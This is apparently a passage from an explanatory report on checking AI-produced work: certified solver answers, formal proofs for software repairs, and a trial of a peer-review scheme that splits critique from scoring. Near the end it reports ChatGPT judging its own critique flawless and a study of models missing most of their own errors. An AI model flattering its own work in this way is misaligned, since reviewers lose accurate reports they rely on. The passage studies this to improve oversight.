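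Formal methods can prove that a failure is impossible, rather than only report that none was found. A program called a solver searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. If the conditions describe a failure, the answer "unsatisfiable" means the failure cannot happen. The z3 solver, as extended in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), writes a certificate for that answer, and a separate program checks the certificate step by step. Steps that z3 cannot justify appear as explicit holes, and the answer counts as certified only if every step it depends on passes.

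*SWE-Proof* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs for repairs to real software, which cover every input the specification allows, including those no test has tried. For the online shop's payment code, such a proof could rule out double charging under every possible delay, if the specification correctly describes the payment company's behaviour. The proof also applies to a version of the program written for the verification tool, so someone still has to confirm that the code in use does the same thing. *TLA-Verus* (2026) warns that a formal checker can accept an empty proof, one that assumes what it was supposed to show.

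### Reviewers who check each other's critiques

Many outputs have no formal specification. For example, a scientific paper's originality and importance are matters of judgement, and a referee can reject the paper for reasons that nobody examines. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, by Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), proposes that whoever writes a critique should not also decide how much it counts.

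The scheme has two tracks. In one, an AI writes a critique without a score, and people assess the critique and score the paper. In the other, people write the critiques, and an AI assigns the score that each critique seems to support. The AI also checks whether the paper supports the criticism, whether the reviewer understood the paper, and whether the problem is serious enough to justify its influence on the decision. The area chair, a senior reviewer, sees the results of both tracks and decides. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the AI's check also covers praise, so an unsupported recommendation to accept a paper can be challenged.

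The researchers tried the scheme on one paper that a major AI conference had rejected in 2025. The paper's four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT 5.1 read their comments without the scores and inferred scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8. The largest gap was for the reviewer who gave a 3, whose criticisms seemed to support a borderline score rather than a clear rejection. ChatGPT also called that review superficial, inaccurate and misguided, and found at least one problem with each of the other three.

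In the other track, four newly recruited people scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the AI's critique. All four found this easier than writing a normal review, but only two opened the paper. Their scores may be close only because the same critique influenced them all. The area chair rejected the paper, as the conference had. The trial covered one paper and had no correct answer to compare against, so it shows that people can carry out the procedure, but not that it leads to better decisions.

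When the researchers asked ChatGPT to assess its own critique, it gave the paper an 8 and found no faults in the critique. Han cites a study in which 14 openly available models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. An organisation that uses one model to write critiques should therefore have a different model, or a person, check them.
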